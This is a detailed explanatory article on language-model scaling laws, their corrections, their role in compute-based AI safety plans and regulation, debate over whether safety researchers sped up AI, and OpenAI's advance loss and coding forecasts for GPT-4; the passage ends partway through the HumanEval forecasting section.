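# Scaling laws as the basis of AI safety plans that depend on predicting capabilities

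## Scaling laws and the safety strategy built on them

Scaling laws are measured regularities in deep learning. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, they relate a model's error in predicting text to the size of its network, the amount of text it was trained on and the computation used to train it. The error falls smoothly as these grow, following a formula simple enough that researchers can fit it to small, cheap models and estimate the error of a much larger one. The best-known early version came from OpenAI, where Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues measured the pattern over many orders of magnitude in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). A team at DeepMind corrected part of their result two years later.

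AI safety plans came to rely on this regularity. Some companies tied their tests for dangerous abilities to increases in training computation, some legislation imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, and forecasters have used the growth in computation to estimate when AI will reach particular abilities. All of these plans require predicting what models will be able to do, but a scaling law predicts only their error in predicting text.

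### Loss, perplexity and FLOP

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary (50,257 tokens in the OpenAI experiments) a probability of coming next. Developers train the model on real text. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. Repeating this over billions or trillions of tokens is called *pretraining*.

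*Loss* scores a model's prediction of the next token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that followed. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6. *Pretraining loss* is the average loss over a large body of text the model has not seen. It is measured in nats per token, and dividing by 0.69 converts it to bits per token. It is also called cross-entropy loss or log-perplexity.

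*Perplexity* is the exponential of the loss in nats. A model with a perplexity of 7 is on average as uncertain as if seven tokens were equally likely. A model that had learned nothing and spread its probability evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a perplexity of 50,257 and a loss of 10.8 nats. Good prediction is also good compression, because likely tokens can have short codes. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, treats this equivalence as central to modern AI and describes most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large body of data.

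*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, for floating-point operation, and it is a count, not a speed. A rule of thumb gives the total. For each token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the way forward through the network, and working out the adjustments costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens needs

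$$C \approx 6ND.$$

### The 2020 formula and its straight line

Kaplan and colleagues trained models with as few as 768 parameters and as many as 1.5 billion, on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. All the main results concern Transformers, the type of network that most language models use. The shape of the network, for instance whether it was deep or wide, hardly mattered within broad limits. Scale did. For compute, divided as well as possible between model size and training time, they fitted

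$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where $C_c$ is a constant of about $2.7 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP. This is a power law: one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. An exponent of 0.050 is small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by $10^{-0.050}$, or 0.89, and the next tenfold increase multiplies what remains by 0.89 again. They fitted similar laws for the number of parameters (exponent 0.076, so that doubling the model takes about 5% off the loss) and for the number of training tokens (0.095), each holding when the other ingredients were plentiful.

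Taking logarithms of both sides shows why these laws look so persuasive on a chart:

$$\log L = 0.050 \log C_c - 0.050 \log C.$$

The first term on the right is constant, so $\log L$ is a straight line in $\log C$ with a slope of −0.050. On logarithmic axes, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from a thousand to ten thousand is as long as the step from a billion to ten billion. Researchers can fit a line to the results of small models and extend it to predict the loss of larger ones. The compute trend held over about eight orders of magnitude.

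It could not hold forever. Text is not fully predictable, even for an ideal reader, so loss has to level off somewhere above zero, and the 2020 formula has no such floor. The textbook version in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds one:

$$L(C) = L_\infty + A C^{-\alpha}.$$

Here the plot is a straight line only after the floor $L_\infty$, the *irreducible loss*, is subtracted from the loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* also treats the law as a local empirical model, because different experimental conditions can produce different slopes.

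Kaplan and colleagues knew that the trend of loss against compute had to break down eventually. They estimated that this would happen by roughly $10^{24}$ FLOP, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction, because beyond that point their compute law predicted a lower loss than was possible under their data law. They described that point as many orders of magnitude away, but two years later DeepMind trained a model with more than half that much compute. Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the laws, which made it difficult to determine when to trust them.

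### How to split the budget

Training compute is roughly $6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed compute budget can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) found that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. It concluded that "big models may be more important than big data." Developers roughly followed this advice, training most of the largest models of the next two years on about 300 billion tokens each, regardless of size.

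Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a different answer from more than 400 training runs, with models of up to 16 billion parameters. They estimated the best split in three ways. They trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and recorded the lowest loss that any of them reached at each level of compute. They fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and looked for the bottom of the valley in the loss. And they fitted a formula to all the final losses together:

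$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

with $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$. $E$ is the irreducible loss, the unpredictability of the text itself. The term in $N$ is the penalty for having a model of finite size, and the term in $D$ is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text.

With compute $C = 6ND$ fixed, a larger model size $N$ lowers the size penalty but raises the data penalty, because it leaves less data $D$. The total is lowest where $aA/N^a = bB/D^b$, so the best $N$ grows as $C^{b/(a+b)}$. If $a$ and $b$ were equal, size and data would both grow as the square root of compute. The fitted formula gives compute exponents of 0.46 for size and 0.54 for data. The other two methods gave 0.50 and 0.50, and 0.49 and 0.51. The 2020 figures were 0.73 and 0.27.

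DeepMind's model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. As a test, Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same compute to train Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla answered 67.6% of the questions correctly on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark covering 57 subjects, against 60.0% for Gopher, and it did better on nearly everything else they measured. The margin was large, though they acknowledged that this was only one comparison at large scale.

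Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the 2020 study's error on its learning-rate schedule, which makes training steps smaller over time. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation with over 900 runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They reproduced the 2020 procedure, without a later adjustment it made for batch size, and got an exponent for model size of about 0.85. Counting the operations in the network's last layer, which the 2020 study had left out, lowered the exponent to 0.70. Shortening the warm-up at the start of training, which was too long for small models, lowered it to 0.60. Correcting the learning-rate schedule barely changed it. Tuning the optimiser's settings separately for each model size lowered it to about 0.50, without any learning-rate decay.

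*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) puts more weight on how the 2020 study counted parameters. That study left out embeddings, the tables that translate tokens into the numbers a network works with, which make up much of the total in tiny models. Pearce and Song used the DeepMind formula to simulate models of the 2020 sizes, left the embeddings out, and recovered an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. Their own training runs stopped at 4.6 million parameters, so the larger experiment is the better guide to how much warm-up and tuning mattered, but both accounts trace a good part of the error to small models. Pearce and Song also found that the relation between best size and compute is not really a power law at that scale, although a power law fits it well locally. Developers had relied on that good fit and so split compute wrongly between model size and data.

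*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting the 2020 split of compute between model size and training data to the 2022 one was equivalent to multiplying compute by 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2, and by 4 for models the size of Google's PaLM. Developers can therefore use the same number of FLOP to train quite different models, depending on what they know.

### The 2024 re-fit

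The constants in the DeepMind formula implied that the best ratio was about 70 training tokens per parameter, but Chinchilla had used 20, and the other two methods agreed with 20. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI, a forecasting and research organisation, refitted the equation. They did not have the original numbers, so they reconstructed 240 of the runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart. They kept the form of the equation, but every constant rose. The floor $E$ went from 1.69 to 1.8172, $A$ from 406.4 to 482.01, $B$ from 410.7 to 2085.43, the exponent on model size from 0.34 to 0.3478, and the exponent on data from 0.28 to 0.3658.

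This version gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the rest of the evidence. Besiroglu and colleagues found two causes for the discrepancy. The DeepMind paper had rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. More seriously, the fitting program had stopped before it reached the best fit, as the DeepMind team confirmed. The early stop also explained why the paper's confidence intervals were strangely narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

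The 2022 correction held up, but its constants were wrong. The uncertainty is also wider than the original paper suggested. For training runs of $10^{26}$ FLOP or more, the re-fit is compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. The form of the equation can also be improved. *Skaling* (2026) combines features of the 2020 and 2022 formulas and extrapolates with smaller errors than the 2022 formula on the same sets of runs.

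*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that training on 20 tokens per parameter minimises the loss for a given training budget but does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A company that expects heavy use may therefore train a small model on far more tokens per parameter, accepting a higher loss than it could have achieved with the same compute.

### What ten times the compute does to the loss

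The first column below applies the 2022 formula, with its published constants, to Chinchilla's size and training data. The second column gives the model ten times the compute, divided equally so that parameters and tokens each grow by a factor of about 3.16, the square root of ten.

| | Chinchilla | Ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
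| Training compute ($6ND$) | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Irreducible loss | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Penalty for finite size | 0.083 | 0.056 |
| Penalty for finite data | 0.163 | 0.118 |
| **Loss (nats per token)** | **1.94** | **1.86** |
| Perplexity | 6.9 | 6.5 |

Ten times the compute lowers the loss by 0.07 nats, or less than 4%. The geometric average probability that the model assigns to the right token rises from about 14.4% to about 15.5%. With the 2024 constants, the loss falls even less, from 1.97 to 1.92.

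The extra compute may be more worthwhile than the small drop in loss suggests, partly because most of the 1.94 nats is irreducible. With the floor at 1.69, a better model could in principle remove only 0.25 nats, and the extra compute removes nearly 30% of that. The reducible amount is uncertain, though. The re-fit, which uses largely the same experiments, puts the floor at 1.82, and on its constants Chinchilla has only 0.16 nats left to remove.

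A second reason comes from comparing Gopher with Chinchilla. The 2022 formula gives Gopher a loss of 1.99, only about 0.06 nats worse than Chinchilla's, yet Gopher scored 7.6 percentage points lower on MMLU. Small differences in loss can evidently matter a good deal, but the formula doesn't convert them into differences in exam scores, let alone in the ability to write working software or help someone make a weapon. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability."

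Loss per token depends on the test text and on how the model's vocabulary splits it into tokens, so models from two companies may not be equally good even if both have a loss of 1.94 nats per token.

### Post-training

All of this concerns pretraining, but the models people use have also been through *post-training*, which covers whatever a developer does to a model after pretraining. Its main component is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to high-scoring attempts. Jared Kaplan, who co-led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants, among other things. Developers have also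 used reinforcement learning to produce *reasoning models*, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. A model's abilities can therefore improve while its pretraining loss stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale fitted to many benchmarks, began rising 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived and leading companies turned more of their attention to reinforcement learning. The timing does not prove that these changes caused the acceleration, but the 2020 and 2022 formulas have no term for post-training.

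### From a curve to a safety strategy

Written out as an argument, the strategy of predicting dangerous AI from its scale has four premises.

1. **Compute predicts loss.** Someone who knows the planned compute, and how the developer will spend it, can estimate the loss before training starts.
2. **Loss predicts capability.** A given loss corresponds to a reasonably definite set of things that the model can do.
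3. **Capability predicts danger.** A model that can do those things poses a reasonably definite level of risk.
4. **The signal is visible early enough to act on.** Warning comes while there is still time to add safeguards, delay a release or stop training.

Scaling laws directly address only the claim that compute predicts loss. That claim alone lets a developer use cheap training runs to plan an expensive one, and notice when training has gone wrong because the loss is higher than predicted. This mostly helps with engineering. A safety team can predict the loss of next year's model, but not what the model will be able to do at that loss.

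If loss also predicts capability, forecasters can estimate when an ability will arrive. They can work backwards from the ability to the loss it would require, from that loss to the compute needed, and from the compute to the year in which somebody could afford it. Near Chinchilla's scale, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by only 0.07 nats, so a forecaster who misjudges the required loss by 0.07 nats misjudges the required compute by a factor of ten. Many plans go straight from compute to ability, which leaves the loss step implicit but still necessary. Pachocki would instead use measured loss as a common yardstick for safety standards, which would remove the need to infer loss from compute.

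Regulating by compute also requires capability to predict danger. A legislature that wants to act before a model exists cannot base its rule on what the model turns out to do. It can set a threshold in training FLOP, which the developer knows in advance and an inspector could in principle check against the chips and the running time. The threshold is useful only to the extent that models above it are more dangerous than models below it, and someone has to keep checking this as training methods improve, since the same compute produced a better model in 2022 than in 2020.

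A plan to test models before they become dangerous depends most on whether the tests give warning in time. Suppose a company promises to repeat its tests whenever training compute has grown by some fixed factor. The company does not need to know which ability will appear next, or at what loss, but dangerous abilities must grow gradually enough that none goes from absent to usable between two tests, and the tests must detect the early stages. The interval between tests is then a safety margin. How large it should be depends on how fast abilities can change per unit of compute, which cannot be determined from a curve of loss against compute.

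## Who discovered scaling laws, and whether safety researchers hastened it

Researchers were finding power laws in machine learning long before OpenAI did. They studied how quickly a system's error falls as it sees more training examples, and they called a plot of this a learning curve. The work was mostly theoretical in the late 1980s and the 1990s. David Haussler and others proved upper limits on the error. Shun-ichi Amari and others calculated the average error using statistical mechanics, the physics of systems with many parts. Most of these results were power laws with exponents of 0.5 or 1. With an exponent of 0.5, four times as much data halves the error.

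In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu compared this theory with working systems for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. In each area they trained models on subsets of the data, each about twice the size of the one before, and searched for the model size that did best on each subset. The subsets ranged in size over two to three orders of magnitude, and the experiments took about 50 years of processor time.

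Error followed a power law in all four areas, once there was enough data for a model to do better than guessing. But the exponents were much smaller than the theory had predicted: about 0.31 for images, 0.30 for speech, 0.13 for translation and 0.066 for predicting the next word. Halving the error in next-word prediction would take roughly 39,000 times as much data. Changing the network's design moved the curve up or down without changing its slope. Two quite different kinds of language model had exponents within about 1% of each other.

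Baidu's interest was commercial. Hestness and colleagues wrote that progress through new network designs depended on "unreliable epiphany", and proposed more data and computation as a lower-risk way to improve products. They suggested using learning curves to spot faults in training, decide how much data to collect, and estimate the compute needed for a given accuracy.

Two years later, Rosenfeld and colleagues published *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019), which used a single formula to predict error from data size and model size. The formula has the same form as the one DeepMind fitted in 2022, apart from an extra factor for models so small that they barely beat chance. They tested it on six image datasets and three text datasets, with 42 to 49 combinations of model size and data size for each. On two of the larger datasets, they fitted the formula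 to models with at most a sixteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the data, then predicted the error at full size. The predictions were off by less than 5% on average, though their largest language model had only 41 million parameters.

### What OpenAI added

An engineer could use Rosenfeld's formula to predict the error of a given model trained on a given dataset. Kaplan and colleagues also asked how low the error could go for a given amount of compute, and how to divide that compute between a larger model and more training. They worked with Transformers, and their largest model was nearly 40 times the size of Rosenfeld's. They also tested their models on books, Wikipedia and other text unlike the training data. The loss on this text stayed higher than the loss on familiar text by a roughly constant amount, so improvements carried over to other kinds of writing.

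Kaplan and colleagues named the Baidu study as one of the two earlier studies closest to their own, and added in a footnote that a paper by Rosenfeld and colleagues with similar predictions had appeared after they finished. Their estimate of how much data larger models need was lower than Baidu's. They found that a model eight times larger needs only about five times as much data to avoid a penalty, whereas Baidu's exponent for word models implies about twenty times. In 2022, DeepMind studied how best to divide a fixed compute budget and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion, which falls between the two estimates.

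In October 2020 much of the same group extended the work beyond text in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020). They trained Transformers on about 100 million web images, 100 hours of video, images paired with captions, and computer-generated mathematics problems. They fitted a power law plus a constant, the form OpenAI later used to forecast GPT-4's loss, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The table gives some of their exponents and the effect of a tenfold increase in compute that each implies.

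| Material | Exponent for compute | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 0.19 | 35% off the reducible loss |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 0.10 | 21% off the reducible loss |
| Video | 0.14 | 28% off the reducible loss |
| Mathematics problems harder than those in training | 0.17 | 32% off the reducible loss |
| Language (GPT-3 models) | 0.048 | 10% off the total loss |

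The language row uses total loss because even the largest models gave no usable estimate of the floor for text.

Henighan and colleagues tested whether loss was a good guide to usefulness by taking models trained to generate images and training them further to classify objects. Larger models kept getting better at classification even where their loss at generating images had almost stopped falling, so a nearly flat loss curve could hide improvement at a task people care about. In mathematics, larger models also did better overall, but when two models of different sizes did equally well on problems like those in training, the larger one had no advantage on harder problems.

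They also found that the best model size grew as roughly the 0.7 power of compute in every domain, which looked like evidence of a universal law. Later researchers lowered the exponent for language to about 0.5, so some of the agreement may have come from using similar methods in every domain.

### What the OpenAI group wanted the laws for

The 2020 language paper reads as science and engineering. Kaplan and colleagues compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. In the discussion section, they called for an underlying theory, tests on other kinds of data, and better ways to train large models across many chips, but did not raise safety. They thanked Paul Christiano, who worked at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend), and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the charitable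 funder Open Philanthropy who studied when transformative AI might arrive. Open Philanthropy also partly funded Kaplan's work on *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (2021), which proposed a theory of why the power laws arise.

Most of the evidence for a safety motive concerns Dario Amodei, who guided the 2020 project and now runs Anthropic. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* (2023), that his interest in scale began at Baidu, where his task was simply to build the best speech recognition system he could. He added layers, data and training time, and saw the same consistent patterns each time. He assumed at first that this was peculiar to speech. At OpenAI he saw it again in robotics and the game Dota, and then GPT-1, built by his colleague Alec Radford, convinced him that a model trained to predict text could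 be adapted to many other tasks.

He set the idea out in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". When he spoke to Patel again, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he dated the document to 2017. In it he argued that clever techniques matter little and listed seven things that matter more. Five were the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, and a training objective that keeps working at any scale. The other two concerned keeping the calculations numerically stable.

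Amodei told Fortune (2023) that by the time of GPT-2 and GPT-3, he and the people who left OpenAI with him believed more strongly than most of their colleagues that models would keep improving with more compute, and also that compute alone would not give a model good values. On this view, powerful models were coming whether or not anyone had worked out how to align them.

Safety researchers also wanted large language models to experiment on. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) describes his work at OpenAI on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards the outputs that human judges prefer. He wanted to apply RLHF to language models, but a 2017 prototype was too weak to be worth scaling up. The next year, his colleague Geoffrey Irving started a larger team to apply RLHF to language models. The team had to build much of its own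 infrastructure for large language models because OpenAI was developing GPT-2 at the same time.

All this is good evidence that some safety researchers wanted larger models, but weaker evidence about why anyone measured the laws. Amodei was speaking years afterwards, as head of a company built on the two beliefs he described, and his account can't establish what his nine co-authors on the 2020 paper intended.

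### GPT-3 and the founding of Anthropic

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, four months after the scaling paper. The scaling laws were part of the case for building it. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than 100 times as many as the largest model in the scaling paper, and the trend held. Henighan and colleagues give a compute exponent of 0.048 for the GPT-3 models, compared with 0.050 in the scaling paper.

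Amodei told Patel that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that they would lead where he hoped. Microsoft was about to supply OpenAI with a supercomputer of ten thousand chips, and Amodei reportedly wanted to use all of them for one model, at a time when a few dozen chips counted as a large training run. Some colleagues reportedly preferred to scale up in smaller steps. Amodei also reportedly argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but hold back the release, so that it could use its lead to make the models safe. OpenAI announced commercial access to GPT-3 in June 2020.

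Amodei, Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Brown, who co-wrote the scaling paper, were among those who left to found Anthropic in 2021. In the Future of Life Institute's *Daniela and Dario Amodei on Anthropic*, the founders described a team known for GPT-3 and scaling laws whose members had also done safety research together. The laws reportedly affected the timing of the departure too. If each new generation of models would need far more compute than the last, anyone who wanted to compete had to start soon.

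### Finding the law

People who accuse safety researchers of speeding up AI through scaling laws may mean that the researchers discovered the laws, published them, or persuaded a company to spend money on scaling. Someone could have done one of these without the others, and the evidence for each is different.

Safety researchers probably made little difference by finding the law. Baidu had published power laws for four kinds of task by 2017, for commercial reasons, and Rosenfeld and colleagues had a formula for predicting error from model size and data by September 2019. Anyone with that formula could have derived a compute law by minimising the error for a fixed amount of compute, essentially as DeepMind did in 2022. Someone still had to run experiments on larger Transformers, but such models were becoming common anyway.

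These discoveries were not entirely independent. Amodei had worked at Baidu, and Hestness and colleagues cite a speech recognition paper on which he was first author as an earlier example of power-law improvement. Heewoo Jun co-wrote both the Baidu study and the OpenAI study of images and video. The work of Rosenfeld's group is better evidence of independent discovery. His thesis, *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021), places his results before the theoretical work that tried to explain the laws. Still, the Baidu connection does little to support the claim that safety researchers were essential, since Amodei says he first saw the pattern while trying to build a better speech product.

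Internal documents from Google and DeepMind could help show how much OpenAI hastened the discovery of scaling laws. If engineers there were already plotting loss against compute in 2019, OpenAI sped it up by months at most. Otherwise, it could have been a year or two.

### Publishing it

The Baidu paper shows that publishing a power law was not enough to start a race. It was available for more than two years before GPT-3, and no company responded by training a language model that large. But it gave no scaling law for compute, and its language models were older types that Transformers soon replaced, so it made a weaker case for scaling up than the 2020 paper did.

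The effect of the 2020 paper is hard to isolate because GPT-3 followed so quickly. Most of the largest models of the next two years used about 300 billion training tokens, in line with the paper's advice, but GPT-3 had used about the same number, and competitors may have just copied GPT-3. If they did follow the paper, its mistaken advice wasted some of their compute, which would have offset some of the encouragement they took from it.

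If OpenAI had kept the equations secret but still released GPT-3, competitors would have seen that a model 100 times larger was much better, which was most of what they needed to know. The equations were useful for choosing a model's size and predicting its loss, but probably mattered less to the decision to compete. Competitors' planning documents from between the equations' publication in January 2020 and GPT-3's release that May would be the best test. A proposal from that period for a very large model, justified by the OpenAI curves, would be evidence that publication mattered. Proposals that appear only after May would suggest that GPT-3 was the cause.

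AI companies still face this choice. When Pachocki published OpenAI's internal perplexity figures in November 2026, he acknowledged that they gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He judged that the industry's need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage.

### Spending money on it

The case that safety researchers had a large effect is strongest for spending. A small group at OpenAI was confident in scaling early, when few others were. Google had invented the Transformer and had far more money than OpenAI, but it did not make language models a company-wide priority until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

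OpenAI influenced DeepMind's work by 2022, so that work can't show whether DeepMind would soon have done the same without OpenAI. Christiano notes that Irving, who had led OpenAI's work on training language models with human feedback, moved to DeepMind. Irving reportedly made the case there for scaling language models, and DeepMind then reportedly put more resources into them because of GPT-3. DeepMind's 2022 paper was also an attempt to improve on OpenAI's scaling laws.

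The argument for a small effect relies instead on rising compute. According to his introduction on Clearer Thinking, Danny Hernandez, who worked on scaling laws at OpenAI and later turned to alignment, helped show that the compute used in the largest training runs grew tenfold every year between 2012 and 2017. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier model of its type. On such a trend, a training run ten times larger than its predecessors is only about a year early. But the trend resulted from companies' decisions to spend more, so it would have continued without OpenAI only if others had been willing to pay for it. Safety researchers were at least not the only people who believed in scale. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson" that methods that exploit more computation win in the end, and Amodei told Patel that this was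 basically his own hypothesis.

Published estimates of the time gained range from days to years. Christiano guesses that his own work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI, from 2017 to 2020, put him among the top 100 people accelerating AI but not the top ten. He thinks it sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days (0.3% of three years is about three days). His estimate doesn't include the combined effect of everyone with similar motives.

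In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated how much sooner general AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. Habryka suggested that the release had led to about $10 billion of extra investment, out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion in AI in 2023. Christiano estimated that 2–5% more investment would bring general AI forward by one or two weeks, and that the full effect of the release was one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. He guessed that each dollar ChatGPT drew in would speed up general AI three to five times as much as a dollar of other AI spending, because more of the money would be aimed directly at that goal. He also thought ChatGPT might have greatly intensified the race between Google and Microsoft.

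Those numbers are for ChatGPT, and neither man gave one for scaling laws. But Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 changed investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT. If investment is what matters, his estimate for GPT-3 should be higher than 8 to 16 weeks. Christiano, though he was defending the record of safety researchers at OpenAI, wrote that the best argument that safety researchers had done harm was their part in training language models, rather than RLHF.

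At the other extreme, one critic estimated that OpenAI's bet on GPT sped up progress by three to seven years, but admitted to eyeballing the figure. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a history in which nobody founded an AI company out of concern about safety, and the public first encounters language models in 2025, more than two years later than it actually did. That date is an assumption in a story written to make a point.

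Some estimates are in weeks and others in years partly because people are estimating different things. The estimates in years are about when ChatGPT-like models arrived. Christiano and Habryka were estimating when much more powerful AI would arrive, which depends on many later steps. An early start may bring the first useful models forward by years but later, more powerful ones by much less, because companies that start late can copy what worked and use better chips.

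Company budgets would be better evidence than any of these guesses. Companies know when they approved large training runs, how many chips they ordered and what reasons their staff gave. OpenAI's bet made a difference of only months if Google had already approved a model of GPT-3's size before May 2020, but the difference could be years if Google and others had repeatedly turned such projects down.

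### Whether the speed-up did net harm

If the bet brought ChatGPT-like models forward by three years and dangerous AI forward by one, researchers would have one year less in total but two more years to study models that resemble the dangerous ones. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much safety work they can do without such models.

Christiano thinks most effective safety work will happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, because only those systems will show realistic forms of the problems. He also argues that delay can create *overhang*, meaning progress that is possible but that nobody has yet made. If companies hold back while chips get cheaper, they can later scale up very quickly from a low level of spending. He would rather have training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, because the higher price leaves less room for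 a sudden jump. He expects these effects to cancel most of the benefit of a delay. He made the argument mainly in defence of RLHF, but it applies at least as well to scaling.

The overhang argument is weaker if spending on AI increases the supply of chips. Large training runs raise demand, chipmakers expand, and companies then have more hardware than they would otherwise have had. Early spending then adds to the capacity for later jumps as well as using some of it. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka was more worried about the number of competitors. He expected regulation to be harder to pass with both Google and Microsoft committed to AI, and he considered both companies less careful than the leading AI labs of the time. A commenter replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller rivals, and that sudden progress might make the public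 more willing to regulate.

Another defence is that the safety-minded founders brought their worries into the industry. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* describes an imagined history in which language models take over office work and nobody discusses catastrophic risks, whereas some of the people who actually built the models warned of those risks from the start. The warnings were a benefit if they led to precautions, but much less of one if they mainly attracted talent and investment to the companies giving them.

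Early knowledge of the laws also gave people time to forecast and prepare. Later in 2020, Cotra drew on scaling research in a forecast of transformative AI, and companies and governments have since included compute in their safety rules. This is a good reason to have found and shared the laws, but a much weaker reason to have spent heavily on GPT-3. Forecasters could have used the curves from smaller models, though with less confidence that the trend would continue. The value of the preparation also depends on what the laws can predict. Amodei told Patel in 2023 that loss was sometimes predictable to several significant figures, but that it was very hard to predict when a model would learn arithmetic or start to write code.

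## OpenAI's advance forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI tried to predict both the loss and the coding ability of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes the forecasts in a short section. The loss forecast and most of the coding forecast succeeded, though OpenAI had selected the coding problems partly because it could forecast performance on them.

OpenAI made advance forecasts for GPT-4 mainly because a training run of that size is too expensive to repeat, whereas a developer can train a small model many times and keep the best settings. In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it had rebuilt its training software over two years and trained GPT-3.5 as a "test run", which exposed some bugs. If the software behaved the same way at every scale, OpenAI could use small models to predict how the large one should turn out.

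### Forecasting the loss

The procedure had five steps.

1. Train a series of small models with the methods planned for GPT-4, none using more than one ten-thousandth of its compute.
2. Measure each model's final loss on the same unseen text.
3. Fit a curve, $L(C) = aC^b + c$, to the results.
4. Put GPT-4's planned compute into the formula.
5. Train GPT-4 and compare its loss with the forecast.

Here $c$ is the irreducible loss and $b$ is negative. OpenAI's chart gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, so GPT-4 has $C = 1$ and its predicted loss is $a + c$. If $b$ were, hypothetically, −0.1, a model with one ten-thousandth of the compute would have about 2.5 times GPT-4's reducible loss. Predicting GPT-4's loss from models that small requires accurate estimates of both $b$ and $c$.

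OpenAI tested the forecast on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data. A model that had memorised the code would have a low loss on it even if it predicted new text poorly. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the run began, without using any partial results, and GPT-4's final loss fell on the predicted curve.

OpenAI called the forecast highly accurate but gave no figure for the error. It also withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, so outsiders can't redo the fit. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, which would mean the largest of the small models used at most $2 \times 10^{21}$, roughly 1/300 of Chinchilla's compute. The estimate also puts GPT-4 well past $10^{24}$ FLOP, where Kaplan and colleagues had expected their formula to break down. If OpenAI's account is right, the forecast is strong evidence that compute predicts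 loss across four orders of magnitude, at least for a developer who keeps the same training recipe.

### Forecasting the code

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python programming exercises. A model writes a program for each, which is then run against tests. The model's pass rate on a problem is the share of its many attempts that pass. OpenAI wanted to forecast GPT-4's pass rates from models trained with at most one thousandth of its compute, but on many of the problems those models' attempts very rarely passed.

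It did not extrapolate the ordinary average. For each problem it took the logarithm of the pass rate, then averaged the logarithms over a group of problems $P$. The result followed an approximate power law:

$$-E_P[\log(\text{pass rate}(C))] = \alpha C^{-k}$$

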